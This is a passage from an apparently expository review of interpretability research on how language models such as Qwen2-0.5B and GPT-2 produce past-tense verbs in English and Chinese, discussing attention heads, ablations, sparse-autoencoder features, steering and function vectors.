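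The way a model scores words may explain this looseness. A head's score for a word depends on the word's stored vector, so words with similar vectors get similar scores. Suppose the stored vectors are (3, 1) for "visit", (3, −1) for "visited" and (0, −1) for "walked". A copy head that writes (1, 0) gives "visit" and "visited" 3 points each and "walked" none. If another head adds (0, −1) for the past tense, the totals become 2 for "visit", 4 for "visited" and 1 for "walked". Real vectors have hundreds of entries and are less tidy. Zhang and colleagues note that verb meaning and tense do not seem entirely separate in Qwen's heads.

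In Chinese, exact copying would be enough, because the answer 参观 already appears in the prompt. In the English "yesterday" prompt, exact copying would wrongly produce "visit". The same heads can work for both languages because they raise the scores of all the verb's forms. Head 21.3 was often active in both languages.

Zhang and colleagues then set the outputs of the copy heads to zero and measured how far verbs fell in the model's list of predictions:

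| Words | Average fall in rank |
|---|---|
| English past forms | 141.95 places |
| English present forms | 221.39 places |
| Chinese verbs | 201.82 places |

Ablating the heads harmed performance in both languages, which is the main evidence that English and Chinese share them. In English, the model largely lost the ability to choose the right verb after the ablation, but its top predictions were still mostly past-tense verbs, so different components seem to supply the verb and the tense.

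The researchers do not report what happens when they zero randomly chosen heads, so the figures do not show how important these heads are compared with others. The figures also do not show that the heads matter more in Chinese than in English, because Qwen ranks the expected word first much less often in Chinese even before the heads are zeroed.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that past forms fell less than present forms because the past-tense heads were still working and suppressing the present forms. The spacing of the logits could also contribute. Few words have very high logits, and many more are closely spaced lower down. On "yesterday" prompts, the present form usually starts below the past form, so the same drop in logit may move it below more words. Comparing the change in the two forms' logits would separate these explanations.

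Copy suppression could also make the copy heads look less important than they are. When McDougall and colleagues disabled the name movers in GPT-2 small, the negative heads had less to suppress and lowered the correct name less than before. This accounted for 39% of the compensation they measured. Qwen also has negative name movers, including 22.6 and 23.12, which come after the copy heads in layer 21. If these also suppress verbs, they would do so less when the copy heads are zeroed, offsetting some of the loss.

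On an English "yesterday" prompt, suppressing the word already in the text, "visit", would help the model produce "visited". On the Chinese prompt, the word already in the text is the answer, so suppressing it would make a correct response less likely. This might contribute to Qwen's low success rate in Chinese, but Zhang and colleagues tested these heads only on names.

It is also unclear how the copy heads find the verb, since the researchers patched only the tense contrast. A simple induction head at "also" could not find the verb by itself, because "also" occurs only once in the prompt. But the verb follows the first "I", so an induction head at the second "I" could find it, and a later head could then move that information to "also". Patching between prompts with different verbs, as described earlier, could test whether the model uses this route.

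Patching could also test whether the copy heads carry a verb's meaning across languages. Researchers could patch the output of head 21.3 on a Chinese prompt with 参观 ("visit") into an English prompt with a different verb. If this made "visited" more likely, the head's output would have much the same effect on later layers in both languages. The ablation shows only that the predictions in each language depend on these heads.

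### Shared between languages, separate between tasks

In Qwen, the heads that copy verbs in both English and Chinese appear not to copy names, although both tasks require the model to repeat something from earlier in the text. Zhang and colleagues list Qwen's name movers as 16.0, 20.11, 21.5, 21.6, 21.11 and 21.12. None of these is a verb-copying head, although four are in the same layer.

The two lists come from different methods, however. The researchers found the name movers by their effect on the choice between two names, and the verb-copying heads by how strongly they promote verb forms. A head that contributes a little to both tasks might appear in only one list, or in neither. Zeroing heads 21.3, 21.4 and 21.13 on the prompts with names would show whether they matter for that task.

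In other cases, models do reuse heads across tasks. Merullo and colleagues compared the name task with one about coloured objects. The prompt for the second task gives GPT-2 Medium one worked example, then lists "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. The two tasks differ in grammar and subject, but both require the model to choose one of several words in the text and repeat it.

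The researchers ran path patching on both tasks and compared the most important heads. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 were in both, including most of the heads that copy the answer. Three inhibition heads and the negative head 19.1 were used only in the task with names. The other three heads were used only in the colour task, where they bring information about the object in question to the final position.

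GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, although its answer was always one of the three colours listed. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over both right and wrong colours. When they forced these heads and the negative head to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the circuit for names. This is stronger evidence of reuse than an overlap between the lists of heads used in two tasks, because it shows that the heads had the same effect on later heads in a new task once they attended to the wrong colours.

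Two other tasks had much less in common with the one about names. Merullo and colleagues counted the components that GPT-2 Medium uses to complete "The capital of France is ___" and to continue a range of years with a later year. These counts include feed-forward layers, which contribute heavily to the model's output in both tasks.

| Task | Components also used for names |
|---|---|
| Colours of objects | 25 of 32 (78%) |
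| Capital cities | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Later years | 3 of 18 (17%) |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the first is a share of all the heads in either circuit and the others are shares of one task's components. Even so, tasks seem to share more heads when they require similar steps. For capitals, four of the seven heads that move the answer to the end of the text are the same. The earlier processing, which retrieves a fact that the prompt does not contain, is different.

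*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from this research that neither reuse nor its absence should be assumed in a new setting. It also notes that both of its own tasks end in a yes-or-no answer, so any heads they share may handle the answer rather than the reasoning before it. The same problem arises with shared copy heads, which act near the end of the computation. English and Chinese could share the heads that promote the verb but use different ones to find it.

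Overlap may also depend on a model's size. In two larger versions of GPT-2, Merullo and colleagues compared the names and colour tasks by listing the ten heads with the largest direct effects on each. Five heads were on both lists in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several of the XL heads important for names also copied words in the colour task. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more possible routes to the same answer. If this applies to languages as well, a large multilingual model could use different heads for English and Chinese while carrying out the same steps in both.

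## Signalling the past: tense heads and tense features

When Zhang and colleagues zeroed the copy heads, Qwen stopped predicting the right verb but still mostly predicted past-tense forms. Some other part of the model must therefore signal the past. In path patching on the English prompts, two heads in layer 19 (19.4 and 19.5) influenced the final logits more than any others. The copy heads in layer 21 had smaller effects, as expected of heads that raise the logits of "visit" and "visited" together.

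### Two heads that favour past forms

Zhang and colleagues projected the output of heads 19.4 and 19.5 onto the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens included "was", "were" and the past forms of verbs unrelated to the one in the prompt. The researchers call the two heads "past-tense heads".

Head 19.4 is often active on the English prompts but rarely on the Chinese ones, whereas the copy head 21.3 is often active on both. The two languages share many active heads in the early layers and far fewer in the later ones. In layers 19 and 20, almost no heads are often active on the Chinese prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the additional late heads in English handle the inflection that Chinese does not need. These heads could also do other work that only English text requires. If 19.4 were just as active on English prompts about names, its activity would be weak evidence that it handles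 tense.

It is also unclear which words the heads respond to. In the reversed prompt, "Yesterday I visited. Now I also ___", both "Yesterday" and "visited" signal the past, but the correct answer is "visit". Heads that respond to any sign of the past would push the model towards "visited" here too, and could contribute to its errors on about three in ten of these prompts. If so, accuracy on the reversed prompts should rise when researchers zero the heads.

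### What changes without the heads

Zhang and colleagues set the outputs of 19.4 and 19.5 to zero and looked at how far words moved in the model's list of predictions:

| Words | Average change in rank |
|---|---|
| English present forms of the verb | Up 83.21 places |
| Correct English past forms | Almost none |
| Unrelated English past forms | Down slightly |
| Correct Chinese verbs | Up 4.58 places |

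After the ablation, the second most probable token in English was a present-tense verb. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress present-tense verbs in English, but not in Chinese, and that this helps the model tell past and present forms apart.

The present forms rose by 83.21 places on average, so they must have started at least that far below first place on average. A few verbs that started very low could account for much of the total rise, which is about 5,160 places over 62 verbs. As with the copy heads, the researchers give no figures for randomly chosen heads.

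### Suppressing the present or promoting the past

A present form can rise in rank even if the heads never lowered its score. In this invented example, the past-tense heads add 2 to the logit of every past form and leave "visit" alone:

| Candidate | Logit with the heads | Logit without the heads |
|---|---|---|
| visited | 12 | 10 |
| went | 9 | 7 |
| did | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| walked | 8 | 6 |
| visit | 7.5 | 7.5 |

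Without the heads, "visited" stays first but the unrelated past forms fall, so "visit" moves from fifth place to second. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern, and it fits the list of words that the heads promote. Suppression of the present would produce a similar pattern, so the ranks do not show whether the heads promote past forms or suppress the present. The logits would, because if the heads suppress the present, the logit of "visit" should rise when researchers remove them.

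The example also shows how path patching can single out heads whose removal doesn't change the answer. The logit difference between "visited" and "visit" falls from 4.5 to 2.5, a large change, but "visited" still has the higher logit. Patching may also disturb the model more than zeroing does, because it replaces the heads' output with their output on the "now" prompt, where they might promote present forms. If that output added 1 to "visit" and nothing to "visited", the difference would fall to 1.5.

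The ablation by Zhang and colleagues supports the claim that the two past-tense heads widen the gap between forms such as "visited" and "visit". It does not show that the heads are crucial for completing the English task, as they write. Removing the heads leaves the correct past form at roughly the same rank, whereas removing the copy heads lowers it by about 142 places. They report only ranks for the past-tense heads, although they report accuracy after removing the late feed-forward layers, which the next section covers. If "visited" remains more probable than "visit" on nearly every prompt, the model does not need these two heads to choose the form. Other components may already favour the past, or may compensate once the heads are gone.

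According to the paper's appendix, past-tense verbs move forward when the researchers remove the heads, but in the main text, present-tense verbs move forward and unrelated past forms move back. The appendix may say "past" by mistake for "present". If the appendix is correct as written, the heads suppress past forms, which is hard to reconcile with the words they promote.

### Why a tense head promotes Chinese verbs with 了

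Some of the tokens that the past-tense heads promote are Chinese. Zhang and colleagues give the example 进行了, which they translate as "done". It combines the verb 进行 ("carry out") with the completion particle 了, and Qwen's vocabulary has it as a single token. For such verbs, the model selects between two vocabulary entries in Chinese too, with or without 了.

The expected answer to the Chinese prompts is always the bare verb, so any head that promotes forms with 了 promotes wrong answers. This may be why the correct verb rises slightly in the ranking without the heads, though the rise could also be a side effect of disturbing the model. Qwen already ranks the correct verb first on about 26% of the Chinese prompts. If those verbs stayed first, the others rose by an average of about six places.

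According to Zhang and colleagues, the heads still encode the past strongly when the prompt is in Chinese, even though head 19.4 is rarely active in that language. Both findings can hold because they rest on different measures. Projection ranks words by the direction of the head's output, regardless of its size, while activation frequency depends on how much the head contributes relative to everything else. Head 19.4 could therefore produce a recognisable but weak signal of the past in Chinese. On this view, the head carries a notion of pastness common to both languages, but the model needs it to choose a verb form only in English.

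Head 19.4 might instead favour past-tense words on almost any text, whether or not the text is about the past, because a head can write only in the directions its output matrix allows. Researchers could check this by comparing the head's output on Chinese prompts that end in 昨天我也 ("yesterday I also") and 现在我也 ("now I also"). This comparison does not need two forms of the verb, because it measures the head's output rather than the model's answer. They could then patch the head's output from the Chinese "yesterday" prompt into an English "now" prompt. If "visited" became more likely, later layers would be using the Chinese signal as a marker of the past.

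The presence of 了 also makes it unclear whether the heads respond to past time or to completion. Regular English verbs don't help separate the two, because "visited" appears both in "I visited" and in "I have visited". "Was" and "were" are more informative because they are purely past-tense forms and often describe states that have no completion. The heads may still link them to 了 because English past forms and Chinese verbs with 了 tend to occur in similar contexts.

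### Tense and aspect inside larger models

Larger models seem to represent tense and aspect separately, at least in English. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B using sentences labelled for three tenses (past, present and future) and four aspects (simple, progressive, perfect and perfect progressive). Simple classifiers could identify both tense and aspect from the models' internal vectors almost perfectly.

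The researchers then calculated a direction for each value, such as "past", from the average vector of the sentences that had it, adjusted for how much those sentences varied. They subtracted the past direction from the future direction to get an axis for tense, and made an axis for aspect in the same way from the progressive and the perfect. The cosine similarity between the two axes was 0.02, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so a vector can move along one axis while barely moving along the other. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so the low similarity is not very surprising, but it does count against the idea that these models represent the past and completion as one thing.

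To test whether the directions affect what a model writes, the researchers added them to the residual stream while it was generating text, a technique known as steering:

steered vector = original vector + *α* · direction

The number *α* sets the strength of the steering. When the models could write any sentence, steering produced the intended tense without garbling the text in 94% of cases for Llama and 96% for Qwen. For aspect, the figures were 66% and 51%. Steering worked less well when the prompt required a different form, as when the model had to repeat a given sentence. The best result was then 73%, for tense in Qwen, and the worst was 18%, for aspect in both models. Steering could also change the topic of the sentence. In one case, Llama wrote about a 25-year-old vegetarian instead of a sunset over the ocean.

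The effect also depended on where the past direction was added. In one example, Llama had to repeat "It is snowing". Adding the direction at "It", just before the verb, produced "It was snowing", but adding it at the verb itself had no effect. This would be expected if the model determines a verb's form at the preceding position, where it predicts the verb.

Klerings and colleagues studied only English. They leave open whether models represent the past in the same way when it comes from a verb ("he was") and from a time word ("yesterday"), and whether different languages share a representation of tense. The first question matters for the past-tense heads, which have to link "Yesterday" to a verb form.

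### Sparse autoencoders

The directions in that study came from labelled sentences, so the researchers had to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It is a small neural network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few directions from a long list. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the reason for using only a few at a time, which is that each active direction is then more likely to stand for one understandable concept. Researchers call these directions features:

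vector = constant + Σᵢ (activation of feature *i*) · (direction of feature *i*) + error

In the standard version, training penalises both the error and the total activation, so most features have zero activation on any given token. A feature that is active on "went", "visited" and "was" but not on "go", "visit" and "is" would be a candidate past-tense feature.

Neurons, the single entries in a vector, are harder to interpret than features because they often respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A feature can combine many neurons, which makes it possible to separate such uses. But a feature is not a component of the model, so finding a past-tense feature in the residual stream shows that the information is present at that layer, not which head put it there.

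### Features that many languages share

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used sparse autoencoders to find out whether languages share features for tense, number and gender. They studied Llama-3-8B, which learned mostly from English, and Aya-23-8B, whose developers designed it for 23 languages. They trained an autoencoder for each model on vectors from its middle layer, then looked for grammatical features in those 23 languages:

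1. For each language and each concept, such as past tense in German, they trained a classifier to detect the concept from the model's vectors.
2. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's decision. To avoid a separate patching run for every feature, they multiplied the change in the feature's activation by the rate at which the classifier's score responded to it.
3. They kept the 32 most influential features for each classifier and compared the lists across languages.

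The overlap, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, reached 50%. At that level, two lists of 32 share about 21 features. Overlap was greater for concepts that more languages mark, such as number. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. For past tense and most other concepts, nearly all the languages that the researchers could test shared several features.

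Brinkmann and colleagues then removed features to see whether the classifiers depended on them. They counted a feature as multilingual if it was on the list for at least two languages. This criterion is loose, since a feature shared only by Spanish and Portuguese would meet it. But in Llama, removing the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced the classifiers' average performance to 64%, and removing all of them reduced it only to 61%. The classifiers therefore seem to rely mostly on a fairly small set of features that serve many languages.

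A classifier only reads information from the model, so the researchers also tested whether the features influence what the model writes. They asked Llama to translate between English, French, German and Turkish, and set one feature to a multiple of the highest activation they had seen for it. For example, they used a past-tense feature to try to get a past-tense translation of a present-tense sentence. They tested 64 examples in each setting and counted an example as a success when the classifier's label for the translation changed.

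Changing a single feature was often enough to change the tense, number or gender, usually without affecting other grammatical properties, and the same feature worked in several languages. For some concepts, however, one feature was often not enough. The researchers had to tune the strength of the intervention for each concept and language, and some interventions made the model produce nonsense, such as endless repetition. Success under such extreme settings shows that a feature can change the tense, but not that the model normally uses it to choose a tense. Brinkmann and colleagues also found that some features with a large effect on the classifier had little effect on the model's own output.

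Although Chinese was one of the 23 languages, these results provide limited evidence about it. The researchers could train a classifier only where a language marks the concept and the data label it. Chinese verbs have no tense, so the past-tense results presumably exclude Chinese. The autoencoder for Llama, trained mostly on English text, also captured Chinese less well. When the researchers replaced the model's vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model kept about 81% of its predictive performance in Chinese, the lowest of the nine languages they list, compared with 93% in English.

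### A weaker past-tense feature and less overlap with Chinese

*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compares English and Chinese directly. It searches Llama-3.1-8B for features that match 145 linguistic phenomena, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. For each phenomenon, it uses 50 sentences that contain it and 50 minimally edited versions that do not. A good feature should switch on when the phenomenon is present and off when the edit removes it.

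They found a past-tense feature in layer 8, but changing it had little effect. The researchers strengthened the feature or set it to zero, then asked GPT-4o whether the past tense had become more or less prominent in the model's output. They did the same with randomly chosen features:

| Intervention | Past-tense feature | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen, past more prominent | 12% | 4% |
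| Remove, past less prominent | 48% | 44% |

In 50 trials, 12% and 4% are six successes and two. Removing the past-tense feature was hardly more effective than removing a random one. The evidence for past tense is thin, although Jing and colleagues see clear causal effects for all the features they tested. Their method of strengthening a feature was also crude, because they set its activation to 10 when English features for word forms reached an average maximum of only 0.35 in that layer. They suggest that several features control the same phenomenon, so others can make up for the loss of one. A similar explanation could apply to the past-tense heads in Qwen, since removing them leaves the correct form near the top of the model's predictions.

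The researchers matched 24 phenomena that have similar functions in English and Chinese. The two languages shared fewer features for word forms and sentence structure than for meaning and conversational use. Overlap was higher in the first 16 layers than in the last 16. The result for inflection rests on only the two pairs that concerned word forms, but it suggests that the extensive sharing Brinkmann and colleagues found among languages that mark tense may not extend to Chinese.

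### Shared features and an English-dominated head

A model can have both features shared across languages and a tense head used mainly for English. Features are information in the residual stream, and heads are among the components that read and write that information. Early layers could represent "yesterday" and 昨天 with the same past-time feature. In English, head 19.4 could then read that feature and raise the scores of past-tense verbs. The feature would also be available in Chinese, but it would be of little use for choosing between verb forms.

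The layers in which these results were found fit this account. Brinkmann and colleagues examined the middle layer of their models, whereas head 19.4 is in the twentieth of Qwen's 24 layers. Jing and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both found less in common between English and Chinese in later layers. The tasks also differ, since a classifier that detects the past tense in a finished sentence depends on how the model represents text it has already processed, while the past-tense heads affect which word it produces next. In Jing and colleagues' tests on English sentences, past tense was among the most prominent features in the first three layers, long before the model produces a word.

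No study has yet found the shared feature and the English-dominated head in the same model. The feature studies used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, about 15 times as many as Qwen2-0.5B, and a smaller model may share more or less between languages. With a sparse autoencoder for Qwen2-0.5B, researchers could test whether head 19.4 reads a past-time feature that is active in both languages, and whether removing that feature weakens the head's output.

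Tests in Spanish could show whether head 19.4 is specific to English or works in any language that marks tense on the verb. "Ahora visito. Ayer también ___" has much the same meaning as the English prompt and requires the past form "visité". If 19.4 were often active on such prompts and promoted Spanish past forms, it would be a tense head that isn't needed in Chinese, where verbs don't mark tense. If it were inactive while Qwen still produced the right form, the model would have a separate way of signalling the past in Spanish, even if both languages used the same past-tense feature.

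## Producing the form: what late feed-forward layers do to the verb

Removing the past-tense heads from Qwen barely changed the rank of "visited", so other components must help the model choose the past form. Zhang and colleagues looked for them in the last feed-forward layers. Earlier research on English prompts had found that a model's top candidate often changes from a verb's stem to its past form late in the network, usually at a feed-forward layer.

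### From stem to past form within one run

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, observed this change by reading a model's prediction before the last layer, a technique called the "logit lens". (The same researchers compared the tasks about names and colours in GPT-2 Medium.) The vector at the final position has the same number of entries after every layer, so researchers can compare it with the stored vocabulary vectors at any point and see which token the model would predict if it stopped there.

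They tested models with between 124 million and 176 billion parameters on three main tasks, which were naming a country's capital, capitalising a colour word and putting a verb in the past tense. A prompt for the past tense contained one worked example:

"Today I abandon. Yesterday I abandoned. Today I abolish. Yesterday I ___"

The answer is "abolished". The researchers used 1,567 verbs, both regular and irregular, whose present and past forms begin with different tokens.

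When a model answered correctly, its leading candidates tended to change in the same order. At first, neither the word in the prompt nor the answer ranked highly. Then the word in the prompt rose to the top, and a few layers later the answer replaced it and stayed there. When GPT-2 Medium was asked for the capital of Poland, its leading candidate was "Poland" after layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. For verbs, the stem rose first, and the past form then overtook it.

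Merullo and colleagues place the change about two-thirds of the way through the network, at similar relative depths in models of very different sizes. In the Poland example, the change comes later, in the twentieth of 24 layers.

The logit lens can only detect information that is already in the format the output step uses, and in the Poland example it gave nonsense for the first 12 layers. A model might therefore work out the past form earlier and only later convert it to that format.

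### One layer's output as a past-tense vector

A feed-forward layer changes the leading candidate by adding a vector to the residual stream. If it adds much the same vector for every verb, researchers should be able to record that vector on one prompt and use it on another. Here is an invented example in which each word has a stored vector with three entries. The first two identify the verb, and the third is positive for present forms and negative for past forms:

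| Word | Stored vector | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| visit | (2, 0, 1) | 5 | 3 |
| visited | (2, 0, −1) | 3 | 5 |
| walk | (0, 2, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| walked | (0, 2, −1) | −1 | 1 |

The vector at the final position starts as (2, 0, 1), so "visit" scores highest. A feed-forward layer adds (0, 0, −2), which gives (2, 0, −1), and "visited" now scores highest. The added vector contains no information about either verb, so the same addition would replace "walk" with "walked" if the starting vector were (0, 2, 1).

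To test whether real models work this way, Merullo and colleagues recorded the output of one feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Medium on a single past-tense prompt. They then gave the model a repeating string of unrelated words that included a verb, and stopped just before the verb was due again. The model would normally predict the same verb, and nothing in the string suggested the past. The researchers replaced the outputs of the feed-forward layers from 18 to 23 with the recorded vector and looked at the final prediction. They did the same for the other two tasks:

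| Task | Right answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| Capitalising a word | 53.5% |
| Capital cities | 21.3% |
| Past tense | 7.8% |

The past-tense vector usually raised the past form in the model's ranking of predictions, but not to first place. On average, the past form of a regular verb rose from about seventh place to third, and irregular verbs improved by a similar amount. The vector had no real effect in 19% of cases with regular verbs. The same procedure worked less well for the past tense in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

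In the invented example, an addition can fail if the signal for the present is too strong. Suppose the starting vector is (2, 0, 3). Adding (0, 0, −2) gives (2, 0, 1), and "visit" still leads, though by a smaller margin. A vector recorded on one verb may therefore be too weak for another. The success rate could also be low because the model relies on something else the six layers would have added, which the intervention removed.

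Replacing one layer's output raised the answer's rank but did not bring it to the top. The improvement was about the same for any single layer from 18 onwards, which suggests that several late layers each make part of the change. If Qwen works similarly, removing one feed-forward layer might do little harm, but removing several could have a large effect.

### Removing the last four layers in Qwen

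Zhang and colleagues set the outputs of Qwen's last feed-forward layers to zero and reran the English and Chinese "yesterday" prompts. Their text gives the range as layers 20–24, but their figure gives 20–23. The figure is probably right, because the researchers number Qwen's 24 layers from zero, which makes the last four layers 20–23.

| Measure | Before | After | Prompts, by arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
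| English accuracy | 97.44% | 47.44% | 76 to 37 of 78 |
| English zero-rank rate | 58.06% | 17.74% | 36 to 11 of 62 |
| Chinese zero-rank rate | 25.08% | 24.19% | 16 to 15 of 62 |

The paper gives only percentages, so the counts in the last column are calculated from them, and two of the counts show small inconsistencies. No whole number of prompts out of 62 gives 25.08%, but 16 out of 62 is 25.81%, the figure the paper gives elsewhere for the same test. The accuracy figures do not fit 62 prompts either. The smallest set that fits both has 78 prompts, with 76 correct before the ablation and 37 after it. Elsewhere the paper gives Qwen's accuracy as 96.77%, which is 60 out of 62. The accuracy figures seem to come from a different set of verbs, perhaps an earlier version of the list. These inconsistencies are too small to affect the main result.

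English accuracy is measured by comparing only two words, such as "visited" and "visit", so random guessing would score about 50%. Qwen scores 47.44% without its late feed-forward layers, which is at chance, so it no longer favors the past form overall after "Yesterday".

The model still finds the verb. In the one example Zhang and colleagues show, "visited" falls by only one place, while "visit", "visits" and the Chinese verbs 参观 and 访问 (both "visit") move up to join it among the top predictions. The copy heads promote the same words. This is consistent with the copy heads supplying the verb in all its forms and the late feed-forward layers favouring one form.

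The past-tense heads in layer 19 were still working during this test, but any direct contribution they made to the logits wasn't enough to keep "visited" ahead of "visit". They may act mainly through the feed-forward layers that follow, which could strengthen the past-tense signal. The path patching results allow for this, since they count effects that pass through those layers as direct. Researchers could check by repeating the path patching while holding the late feed-forward layers at their original outputs. If the heads' effect on the logits then disappeared, the heads would be working through those layers.

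The main copy heads are in layer 21, and attention comes before the feed-forward network within a layer. The feed-forward network in layer 20 therefore runs too early to change the form of a verb that only these heads bring to the final position. It could still help by strengthening the past-tense signal, and an earlier head may already have brought over some information about the verb. Zeroing the four feed-forward layers one at a time would show how much each contributes.

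### How far the Chinese result goes

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model uses these feed-forward layers for inflection in English but not in Chinese. The Chinese starting score is a weak basis for this, because Qwen initially ranked the expected verb first on only 16 of the 62 Chinese prompts. The zero-rank rate cannot reveal any further harm on the other 46.

The Chinese score fell by only one, however, from 16 to 15. In English, Qwen kept 11 of its 36 correct answers, or 31%. If the ablation had done the same damage in Chinese, about five correct answers would have remained. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the contrast between the languages holds despite the low starting score in Chinese. The totals could hide changes in individual verbs, since the model might have lost four and gained three others. The correct answers might also have lost much of their lead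 while still ranking first, which the change in their logits would show.

Removing four layers at once is a cruder test than ablating two or three heads. These layers are a sixth of the model's feed-forward layers, and they do many things besides inflection. Zeroing them also puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. General damage should have harmed Chinese too, so the Chinese result is some evidence against it. But English might be more sensitive to the same disturbance, because the model can easily produce "visit" instead of "visited", while 参观 has no alternative form. Zhang and colleagues do not report the effect of removing four other feed-forward layers, which would be a useful comparison.

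The late layers may also help the model stay in the right language. After the ablation, 参观 and 访问 rose among the predictions for an English prompt. Zhang and colleagues cite work that changed a model's output language by switching certain neurons on or off, and some of Qwen's late layers could contain such neurons. Losing them might explain part of the fall in the English zero-rank rate, because Chinese words could then rank above "visited". This loss can't explain the fall in accuracy, since "visit" and "visited" are both English.

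### Answers that are already in the prompt

The two prompts also differ in a way unrelated to language, since only the Chinese prompt already contains its answer. Merullo and colleagues had found that this difference alone determines how much a model depends on its late feed-forward layers, even when every prompt is in English.

The researchers used two versions of the task about coloured objects, with prompts that differed by a single character. In one version, the worked example gave its answer as "Silver", so the model had to turn "brown" in the list into "Brown". In the other, the example gave "silver", and the model could repeat "brown". The researchers then removed feed-forward layers, starting at the top of the network. In the largest version of BLOOM, removing 24 layers reduced accuracy by 17% when the model could repeat the word and by 73%, to 1%, when it had to capitalise it.

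Capital cities gave a similar result. When the prompt already stated that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, "Warsaw" became GPT-2 Medium's top candidate at layer 16 without "Poland" ever ranking first. Merullo and colleagues conclude that attention heads can copy an answer from the text, while feed-forward layers supply answers that the text does not contain. They did not run this comparison on verbs, but the English and Chinese tense prompts provide a similar one.

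The Qwen result therefore has two possible explanations. The late layers may handle English inflection specifically, or they may be needed whenever the model has to produce a word it cannot copy. Qwen's figures would be the same in either case.

Two tests could separate them. In "Yesterday I visited. Yesterday I also ___", the answer is already in the prompt. If Qwen still ranked "visited" above "visit" after the ablation, it would not need the late layers just to write an English past form. In Chinese, researchers could ask for a word that the prompt doesn't contain, such as 巴黎 ("Paris") to complete 法国的首都是___ ("the capital of France is ___"). If Qwen could no longer do this after the ablation, the same layers would also contribute to its Chinese answers.

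### Past forms or whichever form the sentence needs

Even within English, the late layers might push the model towards past forms on any text, or towards whichever form the sentence calls for. The reversed prompt, "Yesterday I visited. Now I also ___", would help distinguish these possibilities, because the model has to turn "visited" back into "visit". Qwen's accuracy on such prompts is 69.4% with all its layers in place. If the late layers always favour the past, removing them should raise this figure. If they favour the form that fits the time word, accuracy should fall towards 50%, as it did on the "yesterday" prompts. Zhang and colleagues report the ablation only for "yesterday" prompts.

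The same layers may also handle endings other than the past tense. Merullo and colleagues asked GPT-2 Medium for the third person singular of verbs, such as "becomes" for "become", and found the familiar pattern in which the stem rises first and the inflected form then overtakes it. For noun plurals such as "albums", the pattern appeared only some of the time. The model's accuracy was only 22.4% on the verbs, compared with 51.6% on the plurals. These results suggest that a late change of form isn't limited to the past tense, but they don't show whether the model uses the same layers or vectors for each ending.

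If the layers serve inflection in general, they should matter in any language that inflects its verbs. If zeroing the four layers made Qwen choose at random between "visité" and "visito" on the Spanish version of the prompt, it would be wrong to call the layers "English-specific". They would be specific to changing a word's form, and zeroing them would not affect Chinese because its verbs don't change form.

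### Function vectors

Merullo and colleagues' vector comes from a feed-forward layer and works near the end of the network. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found another kind of vector that can trigger the past tense. It comes from attention heads and works much earlier.

They began with prompts that show a task through ten worked examples, such as a list of verbs with their past forms, followed by a new verb. To isolate what the model had learned from the examples, they followed these steps:

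1. Run GPT-J on many such prompts and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show a consistent task.
3. On the shuffled prompts, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Choose the ten heads with the largest effect across many tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task of interest.

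The sum is the function vector for that task. The researchers added it to the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-J's 28 layers, on prompts that contained a single word and no examples. Average accuracy across six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. The past tense had the lowest score, at 19.7%, compared with 47.0% for noun plurals and 83.2% for capital cities.

When the verb appeared in a sentence unrelated to tense, the vector led GPT-J to write the past form within its next five tokens in 16% to 67% of cases, depending on the sentence. Without the vector, it did so less than 1% of the time. In a harder version of the task, the model had to give the past form of the last verb in a list. With the function vector and no examples, the much larger Llama 2 70B succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-J and 22% for the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The smaller models' low scores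 may reflect the method or the models' size more than anything about the past tense.

When Todd and colleagues compared the past-tense function vector with the stored vocabulary vectors, the highest-scoring words included "received", "changed", "killed" and "answered". Qwen's past-tense heads also promote past forms of unrelated verbs, so the heads and the function vector look alike in this test. But the function vector does more than raise the scores of such words. The researchers built a second vector that gave almost the same scores across the entire vocabulary, and it produced the right past form in only 6.8% of cases.

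Where function vectors work in the network also suggests that they do more than raise the logits of past forms. A vector that did only that should work at any layer, including the last few, because later layers add to the residual stream without erasing it. But function vectors work best in the early and middle layers and have almost no effect in late ones. Todd and colleagues infer that the vectors trigger further processing in the layers after them. They note that Merullo and colleagues' vectors, by contrast, have most of their effect in later layers and little or none in early ones.

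The two kinds of vector could belong to different stages of one process. Heads in the early and middle layers might signal that the task is to give a past form, and late feed-forward layers might then make the change. It is unclear whether this applies to Qwen's tense prompt. The heads that Todd and colleagues identified mostly attend to the answers in the worked examples, and the prompt "Now I visit. Yesterday I also ___" has no examples. The signal there has to come from "Yesterday", and the heads found by path patching are in layer 19 of 24, much later than most of the heads that carry function vectors.

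### Linear maps from the stem to the inflected form

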